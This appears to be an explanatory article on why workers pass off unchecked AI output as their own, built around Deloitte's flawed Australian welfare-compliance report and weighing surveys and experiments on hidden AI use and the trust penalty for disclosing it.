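# Why people pass off unchecked AI output as their own work, and what makes them check it

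## What does it mean to pass off unchecked AI output as one's own?

Passing off unchecked AI output as one's own means giving someone work that a generative AI system produced, under one's own name, without checking whether it is correct or saying that AI produced it. A generative AI system is a program, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, analysis, computer code or citations in response to a written request. Lawyers have filed such work in court, academics have submitted it to journals, and consultants have sold it to governments. Surveys depend on people admitting to the practice, so it is hard to establish how often it happens.

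People who pass off unchecked AI output as their own fail to do two things. The first is verification, or checking, which means finding out whether the output is true, sound and fit for its purpose. Reading it through for style is not enough. The second is disclosure, which means telling the recipient, voluntarily or because a rule requires it, that they used AI. The two failures harm people in different ways, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent the other, although news coverage tends to treat them as a single offence.

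### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for people on income support. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended. The contract cost A$439,142, according to the newspaper Ara. The department published Deloitte's 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, on its website that month.

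Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read Deloitte's report. One passage credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He concluded that either AI had made the book up or it was "the world's best kept secret". He alerted the press, and on 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about a list of suspect references.

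Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law describe the errors. Deloitte had cited two books by Crawford that do not exist and an article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist. It had also given a real article by Terry Carney a false title. Worse, it had quoted two sentences from a "Justice Davis" in a Federal Court case about welfare debts, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders. The judge's name is Davies, and the orders contain neither those sentences nor a paragraph 25. The review was meant to test a welfare system against the law, and the false quotation concerned when the state may lawfully cut a person's payments.

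Deloitte acknowledged its use of AI in stages. In a press statement drafted on 22 August, it blamed the final formatting of footnotes, in which "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources", and did not mention AI. The same day, it assured the department in a letter that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the invented judicial quotation, and Deloitte eventually had to rewrite its summary of that case in the body of the report.

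On 2 September Deloitte gave the cause of the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. At the end of the project, its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI tool, to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. The firm wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others, and that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at that department, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was responsible. She noted that Deloitte had admitted not following its internal policy on telling clients about AI, and asked it to return the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte repaid the instalment of A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the total fee.

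The department had agreed beforehand that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's computer code, but the agreement did not cover the citations or the case summary. The corrected report, which the department published on 3 October, disclosed the use of AI. In its covering letter, Deloitte described this disclosure as a record of the agreed code analysis, and its list of changes did not mention the AI work that had produced the errors.

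Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations stood. That may well be right for the code analysis, since a false footnote does not change what the code does. It is harder to accept for the legal and policy argument. Deloitte had cited one of the non-existent Crawford books in six footnotes, each with its own page range, and its corrections replaced all six with the same book chapter and no page numbers. It replaced the Adams article on social security with one about the structure of the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. If a writer can replace a source with one so different and keep the same conclusion, the conclusion did not depend much on the original source.

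Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter on 14 October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The partner in charge was leaving the firm (HRD, *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*). By December the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers (Bloomberg Law, *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse*, 2025).

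### Two omissions, four combinations

Whether people check AI output and whether they disclose its use are separate choices, so there are four ways to hand it over. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot to summarise a sixty-page supplier contract for her manager.

| | Disclosed | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Checked** | She compares the summary with the contract clause by clause, corrects two dates, and tells her manager that AI wrote the draft. | She makes the same comparison and the same corrections, and sends the summary without mentioning AI. |
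| **Unchecked** | She forwards the summary with a note: "AI wrote this and I haven't checked it." | She skims the summary for tone, puts her name on it and sends it. |

If the analyst checks and discloses, the manager gets a sound summary and only she is at risk. She may face a disclosure penalty, meaning that he trusts or rewards her less for the same work. If she checks but stays silent, no error harms him, but he can still lose something. For example, the contract may have been confidential and she pasted it into an outside company's system, or he may have wanted to find out how well she reads contracts.

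If an unchecked summary comes with an honest note, the manager must either read the contract himself or knowingly accept the risk. If he passes the summary on without the note, the next reader won't know that it is unchecked. If the summary reaches the manager without a note, he believes that somebody has read the contract when nobody has, so he is unlikely to read it himself. If the summary gives the wrong cancellation date, the company pays for another year.

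Real disclosures are usually vaguer than the analyst's note. In October 2026 the government of Western Australia pressed Deloitte for a refund on its A$166,000 study of merging three Perth universities. Deloitte had stated in the study that it used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread, according to Stanciuc's *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (2026). The study still cited sources that do not exist. Its appendix also gave a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million, though it is unknown whether AI played any part in that error. In November the state suspended Deloitte from government work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026). This is about as close as a public case comes to "unchecked and disclosed", and the disclosure did the client little good, because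 a statement that AI helped doesn't tell the reader whether anyone checked its output.

The federal report is closest to "unchecked and silent", but it does not fit neatly, because checking and disclosure both come in degrees. By Deloitte's account, somebody did review the output, and the department did know about one use of AI. But the review did not catch a non-existent book, and Deloitte had not told the department about the use of AI that produced it.

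### Why the text can be fluent and false

ChatGPT and MyAssist run on language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and selects one. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing so that it assigns high probabilities to continuations typical of that writing.

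The most probable continuation is usually true for facts that thousands of documents repeat, but it is much less reliable for details that appear once or nowhere, such as the page on which a given scholar made a given point. The model generally produces something anyway. In a footnote, for example, there is always a likely way to fill in the author, title, publisher, year and page. Invented content presented as fact is called fabrication, or often hallucination.

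The invented Crawford books had plausible details. Crawford did write a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, and she had published blog posts with titles close to those of the invented books. Federation Press, which Deloitte named as the publisher, exists and publishes Australian law. Deloitte's staff had also given the model their complete source list and asked it to finish the draft citations from that, so supplying the right material did not guarantee correct output.

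Newer systems can search the web and attach links, which makes invented sources rarer, but a long document can still contain false citations even when the error rate is low. If each of 140 citations has an independent one per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or roughly three in four. A genuine source may also not support the claim it is cited for. The complaint about Carney's article went beyond its title. The academic who contacted the newspaper said that Carney argued against the kind of position Deloitte had cited him to support. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and misguided. Even with a working link, one can only find out who was right by reading the article.

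A language model's false sentences are as grammatical and confident as its true ones, so readers can't tell them apart by style. When tidy prose and full footnotes took hours to produce, they were decent evidence that the writer had consulted the sources. A page range such as "112–15" was especially good evidence, because the writer normally had to look it up. Polished work now takes almost no effort to produce, but checking it takes nearly as much as it always did, so readers can no longer infer that polished work has been checked.

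The department's staff had looked at the footnotes before they accepted the report. On 1 July they sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues", which included three footnotes with links to missing pages. Broken links are common, and these don't prove that Deloitte used AI. But the staff asked Deloitte to fix them as a formatting problem, which is reasonable if you assume the firm has read its own sources.

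### Who saves the time and who pays for the error

Any such piece of work involves three parties. The user runs the AI system and hands over the result. The recipient is the manager, client, judge, editor or colleague who relies on that result. The institution is the employer, court, journal or profession that suffers part of the harm when the work is wrong. In the federal case, the users were members of Deloitte's project team, the recipient was the department, and the institution was Deloitte.

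The user's gain is immediate and certain. The team avoided some of the dull work of completing citations by hand in a prescribed style. The harm came later and fell mostly on other people. Department officials spent weeks on letters and meetings, and their files contain a table, apparently made by their own staff, that marks each reference as accurate or in need of review. The department had paid Deloitte to do that checking. Researchers call output that looks finished but leaves the recipient to repair it "workslop". Deloitte's chief risk officer had to direct a second review of the whole report. Crawford and Adams were credited with things they had never written. People whose benefits depend on the system were left with a less credible review of it.

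Deloitte did bear part of the loss, through the refund and the damage to its reputation, and the partner in charge left. But this happened only because of exposure, meaning that the recipient learned of the AI use from someone other than the user. If Rudge had skipped that page, the team would have kept the time it saved and Deloitte would have kept the money. The central conflict is that the person best placed to check benefits from not checking, while the harm from an error falls largely on people who do not know the work is unchecked.

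### What it is not

Deliberate fraud requires knowing that a statement is false and intending others to believe it. Someone who passes off unchecked output usually does not know whether it is false. Nothing in the published letters suggests that anyone at Deloitte knew the Crawford books were fictitious. Unchecked output may mislead the recipient just as badly as fraud, but the remedy differs, because getting a fraudster to check the work would only make the deception more careful.

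Honest over-trust is close to passing off unchecked AI output, and from outside the two can look identical. A person who thinks a chatbot works like a library catalogue may see no need to check its references, much as most people don't check a calculator. The difference is what the user knew about the risk. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that everyone on the team had been trained in the limits of generative AI and in reviewing its output against source materials. That makes simple ignorance a weak explanation in this case, although people can complete such training and still trust the tool.

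Using a tool that the employer has banned is another, separate breach. An employee may put a client's figures into a banned chatbot, verify every line of the answer, and still have broken a rule meant to protect confidential data. People also pass off unchecked output from approved tools. MyAssist was Deloitte's own product and ran on the firm's private servers, but approved tools are as capable as any others of citing books that don't exist.

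Hiding AI use does not prove that the work went unchecked. A careful person may keep quiet for fear of being thought lazy, because nobody asked, or because they think AI is no more worth mentioning than a spellchecker. Errors do not prove that someone used AI either, since people misquoted judges long before it existed. To find out whether someone checked a piece of work, a reader has to ask what they compared it with or open the sources.

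## How common is it, and how far can the surveys be trusted?

Most people who use AI at work have relied on its output at least once without checking it, and most have at some point kept quiet about using it. It is much less clear how often they do either, and nobody has a good estimate of how much work is both unchecked and undisclosed.

### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

The largest survey on the subject comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped to fund it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 32,352 had jobs and answered questions about AI at work. Among the workers who used AI, 66 per cent had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent had made mistakes in their work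 because of it. Over half had hidden their use of AI, and over half had presented its output as their own.

The questions began "At your work, how often have you…", and the possible answers ranged from "never" to "very often". The 66 per cent includes everyone who chose any answer except "never".

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
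| Avoided revealing that they had used AI | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 45% | 16% | 39% |

The 66 per cent includes people who pasted an unchecked summary into an email once as well as people who do it every afternoon. Without the "rarely" answers, the figure drops to 42 per cent, which is a large minority. In the same survey, 56 per cent said that they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always. These findings are compatible because a person can check nearly everything and still have skipped a check once.

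People often read "have ever done" as "usually do", and the report's wording encourages this. According to its executive summary, "over half of employees avoid revealing when they use AI". The present tense suggests a habit, but almost a third of these employees had answered "rarely".

It is also unclear what the survey's most widely quoted figure, 57 per cent, measures. Gillespie and colleagues wrote that 57 per cent of employees had used AI in "non-transparent ways", which include hiding its use or presenting its output as one's own. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that 57 per cent admitted to doing both. But two of the researchers wrote in an article that Stuff reprinted that 61 per cent had avoided revealing AI use and 55 per cent had presented AI content as their own. At least 61 per cent must therefore have done one or the other, and at most 55 per cent can have done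 both, so 57 per cent is neither share. It is probably some kind of average, although the simple average of the two figures is 58. It is safer to quote them separately.

All these percentages leave out the 27 per cent of employees who never intentionally use AI at work. If we count them, the share who have ever relied on unevaluated output falls from 66 per cent to about 48. The survey also defined AI broadly. Nearly three quarters of the AI users worked with general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, but 45 per cent used voice assistants such as Siri. Relying on AI output without evaluating it could therefore include asking a phone for the time in another city and accepting the answer.

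### Newer figures from 2026

The Melbourne answers are now almost two years old, and newer surveys suggest that people are more open about AI, or at least that fewer admit to hiding it. The best-known is by WalkMe, an SAP-owned company that sells tools to guide employees through other software. In June 2026 it surveyed 2,037 US adults who use AI at work. *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026) reports that 32.5 per cent of them had passed off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7 per cent in 2025. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so a gap of sixteen needs another explanation.

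The two figures may measure different things. In its release on the earlier survey, WalkMe (2025) said that 49 per cent had "claimed not to use AI to avoid judgment". Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘AI shame’ is running rampant in the corporate sector*, described 48.8 per cent as hiding their use of AI. A year later, WalkMe described an almost identical figure as the share who had passed off AI work as their own. Denying that you use AI, not mentioning it and taking credit for its work are three different acts. The comparison between years may still hold if only WalkMe's description changed, but not if the survey question changed too.

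The fall from 48.7 to 32.5 per cent is also odd. If WalkMe asked whether people had ever passed off AI work as their own, the share could not fall among the same people. New AI users could lower it, but even if none of them had done it, they would have to make up a third of all users to explain the whole drop.

The share who said they had pretended to know about AI in a meeting fell by almost the same amount, from 45.2 per cent to 28.3. The two admissions are so different that the most likely explanation is something that affected both, such as a different mix of respondents or a change in what people think is worth admitting.

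WalkMe's explanation is that workers are "becoming more comfortable". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, took this to mean that pretending had become unnecessary, and pointed out that WalkMe sells a fix for the problems its survey describes. Comfort could well reduce the number of admissions without changing what anyone does, because a person who regards a chatbot's draft as their own work won't say that they passed it off. There is some evidence that many people see it this way. In a survey of 7,200 adults by Use.AI, which sells access to several AI models, 69 per cent said that work belonged to them if they had given the instructions and approved the final version. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* notes that the company did not disclose how it chose its sample.

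The software company Atlassian reported much more openness in its April and May 2026 survey of 1,006 US knowledge workers, meaning people who work mainly with information. Nearly 80 per cent described themselves as open about their AI use with managers and peers. This is compatible with the Melbourne figure of 61 per cent who had avoided revealing their AI use, because the questions differ and someone who is generally open can still have kept quiet on one occasion.

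General openness about AI use also does not protect the recipient of a particular document. The Australian department knew that Deloitte was using AI on computer code, but did not know that it was using AI on the footnotes.

Atlassian's sample is also unusual, because 94 per cent of it had used AI at work in the previous month. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives much lower figures for US employees as a whole: in August 2026, 53 per cent used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and includes all kinds of jobs, so its figures are the better guide to the whole workforce. If WalkMe's 32.5 per cent holds for the AI users in Gallup's survey, roughly one US employee in six has ever passed off AI work as their own, far fewer than "half of workers". This estimate is rough because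 it combines two different samples.

### One habit, many questions

Other surveys put the share of people who hide their AI use anywhere from 15 to 63 per cent, and much of that range comes from the wording. According to Security Today's *Survey* (2025), a single survey by Laserfiche, which sells document management software, found that 49 per cent of Americans who use AI at work keep it to themselves (the figure in the headline), but only 15 per cent deliberately avoid telling their manager.

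People can keep quiet about using AI without meaning to hide it. In a survey of 500 adults by the software maker Slingshot, 45 per cent of employees kept their AI use to themselves. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports that the youngest workers did so because they feared judgement or thought using AI would look like cutting corners, while many older workers saw no need to mention it. The 45 per cent therefore includes both workers who are afraid of being found out and workers who are hardly deceiving anyone, such as a fifty-year-old who doesn't mention that AI tidied up an email.

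The surveys also differ in whom people were hiding their AI use from. The highest figure, 63 per cent, comes from ResumeBuilder and covers workers who had never told their managers that AI was doing part of their job. The IT company Ivanti found that nearly a third kept their AI use secret from their employer, and Fortune (2025) reports that the most common reason was to have a "secret advantage" over colleagues. An earlier academic survey, *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), counted secrecy from anyone, and found that 112 of 180 users had used a language model secretly at least once.

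Most of these surveys come from companies with something to sell. Those selling training or oversight benefit when AI use looks hidden and chaotic, while those selling AI tools benefit when it looks normal. The numbers aren't necessarily false, but the company chooses the questions, picks which answer goes in the headline and often publishes a press release without the full questionnaire. The Melbourne team published its wording, its answer scales and the weaknesses of its samples, so readers can see what its 66 per cent means.

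### How much people leave out

People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this may have made their own figures too low, even though the survey was anonymous. They found that 47 per cent of AI users admitted to using AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63 per cent had seen or heard of others doing so. The gap between these figures doesn't show how many users hid their own behaviour, because many people can see or hear of the same colleague doing it.

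In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and then about their peers' use. About 60 per cent said they used it, but the students estimated that about 90 per cent of their peers did. The researchers concluded from the students' explanations of the gap that social desirability bias was a key cause. Kale told KQED, a public broadcaster, that students don't want their peers to see them as dishonest or unable to do the work.

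KQED points out that the students may have overestimated their peers' AI use. Some of the thirty-point gap may also come from the question itself rather than from shame. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas says the students had to think of "a representative friend". If exactly 60 per cent of students use AI and all of them answer honestly, the typical student is a user. Every student could then correctly say that a representative friend uses AI, which would put the figure for peers at 100 per cent.

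A list experiment avoids this problem by hiding each person's answer about the sensitive behaviour. Researchers show one group a list of harmless statements and ask how many are true, but not which ones. They show a second group the same list with one sensitive statement added. If the first group averages 1.2 true statements and the second 1.4, about 20 per cent of people must have counted the sensitive one, but nobody can tell who did. Nguyen and Goto used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, and it revealed almost three times as much cheating with AI as direct questions did.

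A list experiment doesn't always give a much higher figure than a direct question. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, tried both on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Asked directly, 11.3 per cent of participants said they had used AI to help with a study. The list experiment gave 14.2 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap may be small because the question was milder. Some studies allow AI help, so it is easier to admit than cheating.

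Sehgal and colleagues also examined what people had actually done. They matched chat histories donated by a separate group of 408 weekly ChatGPT users against 712,930 submissions to Prolific studies, then used an AI classifier to judge whether ChatGPT had answered or materially contributed to each submission. By this measure, 68.4 per cent of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but on only 1 per cent of all submissions. Twenty-one people accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

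This is the best evidence of how far apart "ever" and "usually" figures can be, and both figures describe the same people. An "ever" figure rises with the number of opportunities, and these workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each. It is also sensitive to classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one submission in a thousand, a worker with that many submissions would have about an 83 per cent chance of at least one false flag, while the 1 per cent figure would barely change.

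The chat histories also suggest that the list experiment missed many people who had used AI. About 63 per cent of the people in the Prolific survey used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the donors, at least 43 per cent of everyone surveyed had used AI on a study, three times what the list experiment found. Some of that difference may come from false flags, and some from people who had forgotten a single question to ChatGPT two years earlier, which no survey method could detect.

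None of these studies covers office workers, and at work the bias can be towards overstating AI use. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, 28.4 per cent of the youngest workers exaggerated their AI use to some people and 13.5 per cent played it down to others. People in a company that celebrates AI may be embarrassed to admit that they hardly use it.

### Do people who hide AI use check less?

Surveys cover checking and disclosure in separate questions, so the totals show very little about how many people do both. In the Melbourne survey, 66 per cent of AI users had relied on output without evaluating it and 55 per cent had presented AI content as their own. Those figures add up to 121, so between 21 and 55 per cent must have done both at some point. If we count only people who did each at least "sometimes", the figures are 42 and 39 per cent, and the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 39 per cent.

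Even an exact count of the people who have both skipped checking AI output and hidden their use of AI would not show how many had done both on the same piece of work. In March, an analyst may have disclosed using AI for an internal note she didn't check, and in June kept quiet about using it for a report she checked carefully. She would be included in the count, though she never handed over anything that was both unchecked and undisclosed.

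It isn't clear whether people who hide their AI use check less. Someone in a hurry may neither check the output nor mention the AI. But someone afraid of being found out has a good reason to check carefully, since an invented source would give them away, and someone who has told their manager that AI wrote the draft may leave the checking to the manager. Comparing people who hide their use with those who don't could also mislead. Gillespie and colleagues found that frequent users of AI report more careless and inappropriate use, and frequent users also have more occasions to keep quiet. Hiding AI use and failing to check it could therefore go together even if neither leads to the other.

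A better survey would ask people what they compared their last piece of AI-assisted work with before handing it over, and whether the recipient knew AI had helped. Employers could also match their AI logs against finished documents, much as Sehgal and colleagues did with chat histories. The logs would show who had used AI and for what, but not whether anyone had compared the documents with their sources.

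## Are people right to fear being judged for using AI?

People are mostly right to fear being judged for using AI. In most experiments, people think less of someone who used AI than of someone who did the same work without it or didn't say how they did it. The effect is moderate, varies with the task and the judge, and sometimes disappears when the judge uses AI every day. Nearly all the evidence comes from strangers judging imaginary colleagues, so it is more informative about first impressions than about careers.

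### What people expect and what observers think

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) studied both the fear of being judged for using AI and the judgement itself in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. They ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants, recording their methods and predictions before collecting data. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

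To measure the fear, the researchers asked 497 people to imagine using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and co-workers to find them lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

The researchers measured the judgement by giving 1,215 other people short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. These observers rated the employees with AI help as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups, so they weren't simply marking down anyone who needed help. The result held across 384 versions of the description, which varied the employee's age, gender and occupation.

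People are therefore right to expect to be judged for using AI, but they may overestimate or underestimate how harshly. The two sets of answers can't be compared directly, because the people who imagined being judged were comparing AI with a dashboard, while the observers were comparing it with other help or none. The observers saw none of the employee's work and learned only that the employee had used AI, so strictly speaking the penalty is for using AI rather than for disclosing it. But an employee who discloses AI use gives the recipient the same information.

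In the hiring experiment, 801 people first completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate performed, so choosing out of prejudice could cost them money. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the candidate who didn't use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user. Mentioning AI use could therefore help or hurt an applicant, depending on who reads the application.

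In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either manual tasks, such as handwriting notes, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used traditional tools such as Microsoft Office. Participants who didn't use AI were more likely to see the AI users as lazy, and therefore as a worse fit for the job, especially when it was manual. A chatbot can't help with handwriting, so participants could only have treated AI use as a sign of character there. For the digital tasks the penalty disappeared, and participants rated the AI users as slightly better suited.

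### What disclosure does to trust

In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people always placed less trust in someone who disclosed AI use than in someone who did not. The more than 5,000 participants included students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports three of these results. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 per cent less when the designer disclosed it.

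Delegation alone does not explain the loss of trust. Glessmer (2025) notes that students trusted a professor who disclosed AI grading less than one who said a teaching assistant had done the grading. Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted a human who disclosed AI help less than an AI system working alone. They attribute this to confusion over who is responsible for what when a person and a machine share a task.

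A percentage fall in trust sounds more exact than it is, because a rating scale has no natural zero. For their later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a co-worker. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the other half saw only a spinning "loading" wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a fall of 15 per cent. Such scales usually start at 1. If this one did, numbering it from 0 instead would have made the fall 24 per cent with the same answers.

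Researchers avoid this problem with an effect size called Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. The gap of 0.43 in the warehouse experiment gives a d of 0.46, or a little under half a standard deviation. If we pick one person at random from each group, and ratings follow a bell curve, the person who saw no disclosure will be the more trusting of the two about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 if disclosure made no difference. So disclosure did reduce trust, but many people who saw it still trusted the director more than many people who didn't. The estimate is also imprecise because the experiment had only 94 participants. The true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.9, although a supplementary experiment found the same pattern.

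Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted AI users less even when told that AI had only done the proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and whether or not people already knew that AI was involved.

They explain this in terms of legitimacy, the sense that a practice is proper for its setting. People expect a person to do the writing, grading or deciding, and disclosing AI use draws attention to the departure from that expectation. In the 2026 paper, they split legitimacy into three judgements: whether the behaviour is typical, whether the person is committed to the job, and whether the person is authentic, meaning sincere. People who saw that ChatGPT had drafted the dismissal letter rated the director lower on all three.

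Schilke and Reimann propose that people make these judgements in sequence, first noticing that the behaviour is unusual and only then questioning the person's effort and sincerity. If so, the penalty should fade as AI use becomes ordinary. The experiment can't confirm the sequence because it varied only the disclosure, and the researchers say the links between the three judgements are correlations.

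For the same paper, the researchers also asked 130 people about an acquaintance in human resources who says she uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate, and 54 had none. The 76 described her as "taking the easy route" or as outsourcing her job. The answers covered common practice, doing the job properly and sincerity, which isn't surprising because the researchers asked about each in turn. They disclosed in the paper that they had used ChatGPT to score the answers, and described how they had checked its scores.

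People whose AI use was exposed were trusted less than people who disclosed it. Ober quotes Schilke as calling exposure by a third party, for example through an AI detector, "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned." Exposure reveals both that the person used AI and that they kept quiet about it, so some of the extra loss of trust is probably a penalty for the silence. The two researchers conclude that being upfront may be the better policy, in an article reprinted in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). Whether it is better depends on how likely exposure is, since the AI users who kept the most trust in these experiments were those who said nothing and were never found out.

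### One email, with and without a note about AI

Atlassian ran a larger and more recent experiment in March and April 2026. It showed 961 US knowledge workers the same email, in which an imaginary colleague summarized a business proposal, along with a short note on how the colleague had done the work. When the note mentioned AI, the share of participants willing to recommend the colleague to a senior leader for a high-visibility project was 24 percentage points lower.

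Atlassian's headline finding was that participants rated the colleague who disclosed AI use as "10x lazier". Laziness has no unit, so this is presumably a ratio between the shares of people who called the colleague lazy. A tenfold increase could be a rise from 1 to 10 per cent, with nine people in ten still not calling the colleague lazy, or from 8 to 80 per cent, with most people doing so. Large ratios are easiest to get when the starting share is small. Without the two percentages, we can't work out how many colleagues would think badly of an AI user, so the 24-point fall is much more informative.

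The reason given for using AI also mattered. When participants read in the note that AI had saved the colleague time, 45 per cent rated the colleague's effort favourably and 43 per cent would recommend the colleague. When they read that AI had helped support the team and the client, the figures were 56 and 51 per cent. Both reasons led to worse ratings than not mentioning AI. If these two notes are typical of the disclosures Atlassian tested, about 70 per cent of participants would have recommended the colleague who did not mention AI.

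Participants also described how their own teams treated AI, from prohibiting it to celebrating it. Among those whose workplaces celebrated AI, the laziness penalty almost disappeared, and they rated the AI user as more efficient than the colleague who didn't mention it. Atlassian concludes that "culture is the real fix", but it did not assign people to workplaces at random. Atlassian says cultures that celebrate AI are concentrated in technology-minded industries and in teams that have had the tools longest, so the difference may come from who works there rather than what their leaders did. The conclusion also suits Atlassian, which sells workplace software with AI features.

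### Engineers judging identical code

Code is a useful test because the person judging it can inspect the work. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 software engineers at one large technology company reviewed the same Python code. The researchers varied whether reviewers were told that the code's author was a man or a woman, and whether they were told that the author had used AI. On an 11-point scale, reviewers rated the author's competence at 6.80 on average without AI and 6.18 with it, which is 9 per cent lower. Their ratings of the code itself were 7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

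The results behind this average differ widely between authors and between reviewers. These figures come from Çıtak's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) and Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues' *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026).

| Who judged whom | Fall in competence rating | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, all authors | 0.62 | 0.31 |
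| All reviewers, male author | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| All reviewers, female author | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Reviewers who had not adopted the company's AI tool, all authors | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Reviewers who had adopted it, all authors | not significant | 0.02 |
| Male reviewers who had not adopted it, female author | 1.79 | 0.89 |

Phyliss Jia Gai, one of the researchers, told HR Reporter, in *‘Competence penalty’*, that a male engineer "doesn't get penalized" for using AI. That conflicts with the published fall of 0.41 points for men, which is smaller than the fall for women but too large to be easily explained by chance. The gap between men and women is less certain than the overall penalty. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. The 1.79-point fall is much too large to be explained by chance alone, but it comes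 from a subgroup of a subgroup, where extreme results are most likely.

Other evidence on gender is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports a test in which readers were twice as likely to doubt a woman's competence as a man's, although their AI-made CVs were identical. One reader wrote that the woman couldn't even write a CV herself, while another excused the man because he "just needed a bit of help putting it together". Reif and colleagues also varied gender and found it made no difference.

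The engineers themselves had little fear of being judged. In a separate survey of 919 of them, Acar and colleagues asked whether a manager who knew about their AI use would think less of their coding ability. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged only 1.96 among women and 1.75 among men. If managers judge as the reviewers did, the typical engineer at this company feared the penalty too little. Among engineers who expected a large penalty, 33 per cent had adopted the tool, compared with 61 per cent of those who expected almost none. Fear may have put some engineers off using AI, but not using it could also have led them to expect a penalty. Engineers who don't use AI mark down those who do, so they may assume that their managers would too.

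Butler and colleagues then looked for the same penalty at Microsoft and didn't find it. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, two from authors who had used AI and two from authors who hadn't. The AI label lowered competence ratings by only 0.07 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. Even the largest penalty within the margin of error was less than half the one Acar and colleagues had found. But reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it came from a "Level 1 Engineer" than when it came from a "Principal Engineer".

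Butler and colleagues think the penalty disappeared because AI is normal at Microsoft, where 97.8 per cent of the participants had used it to write code. In the other company, only 41 per cent of engineers had tried the AI tool after a year. Reviewers there who had adopted the tool gave no penalty, which fits this explanation. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells an AI coding assistant, so the company has an interest in the answer, but they describe their data and methods in enough detail for readers to judge the study.

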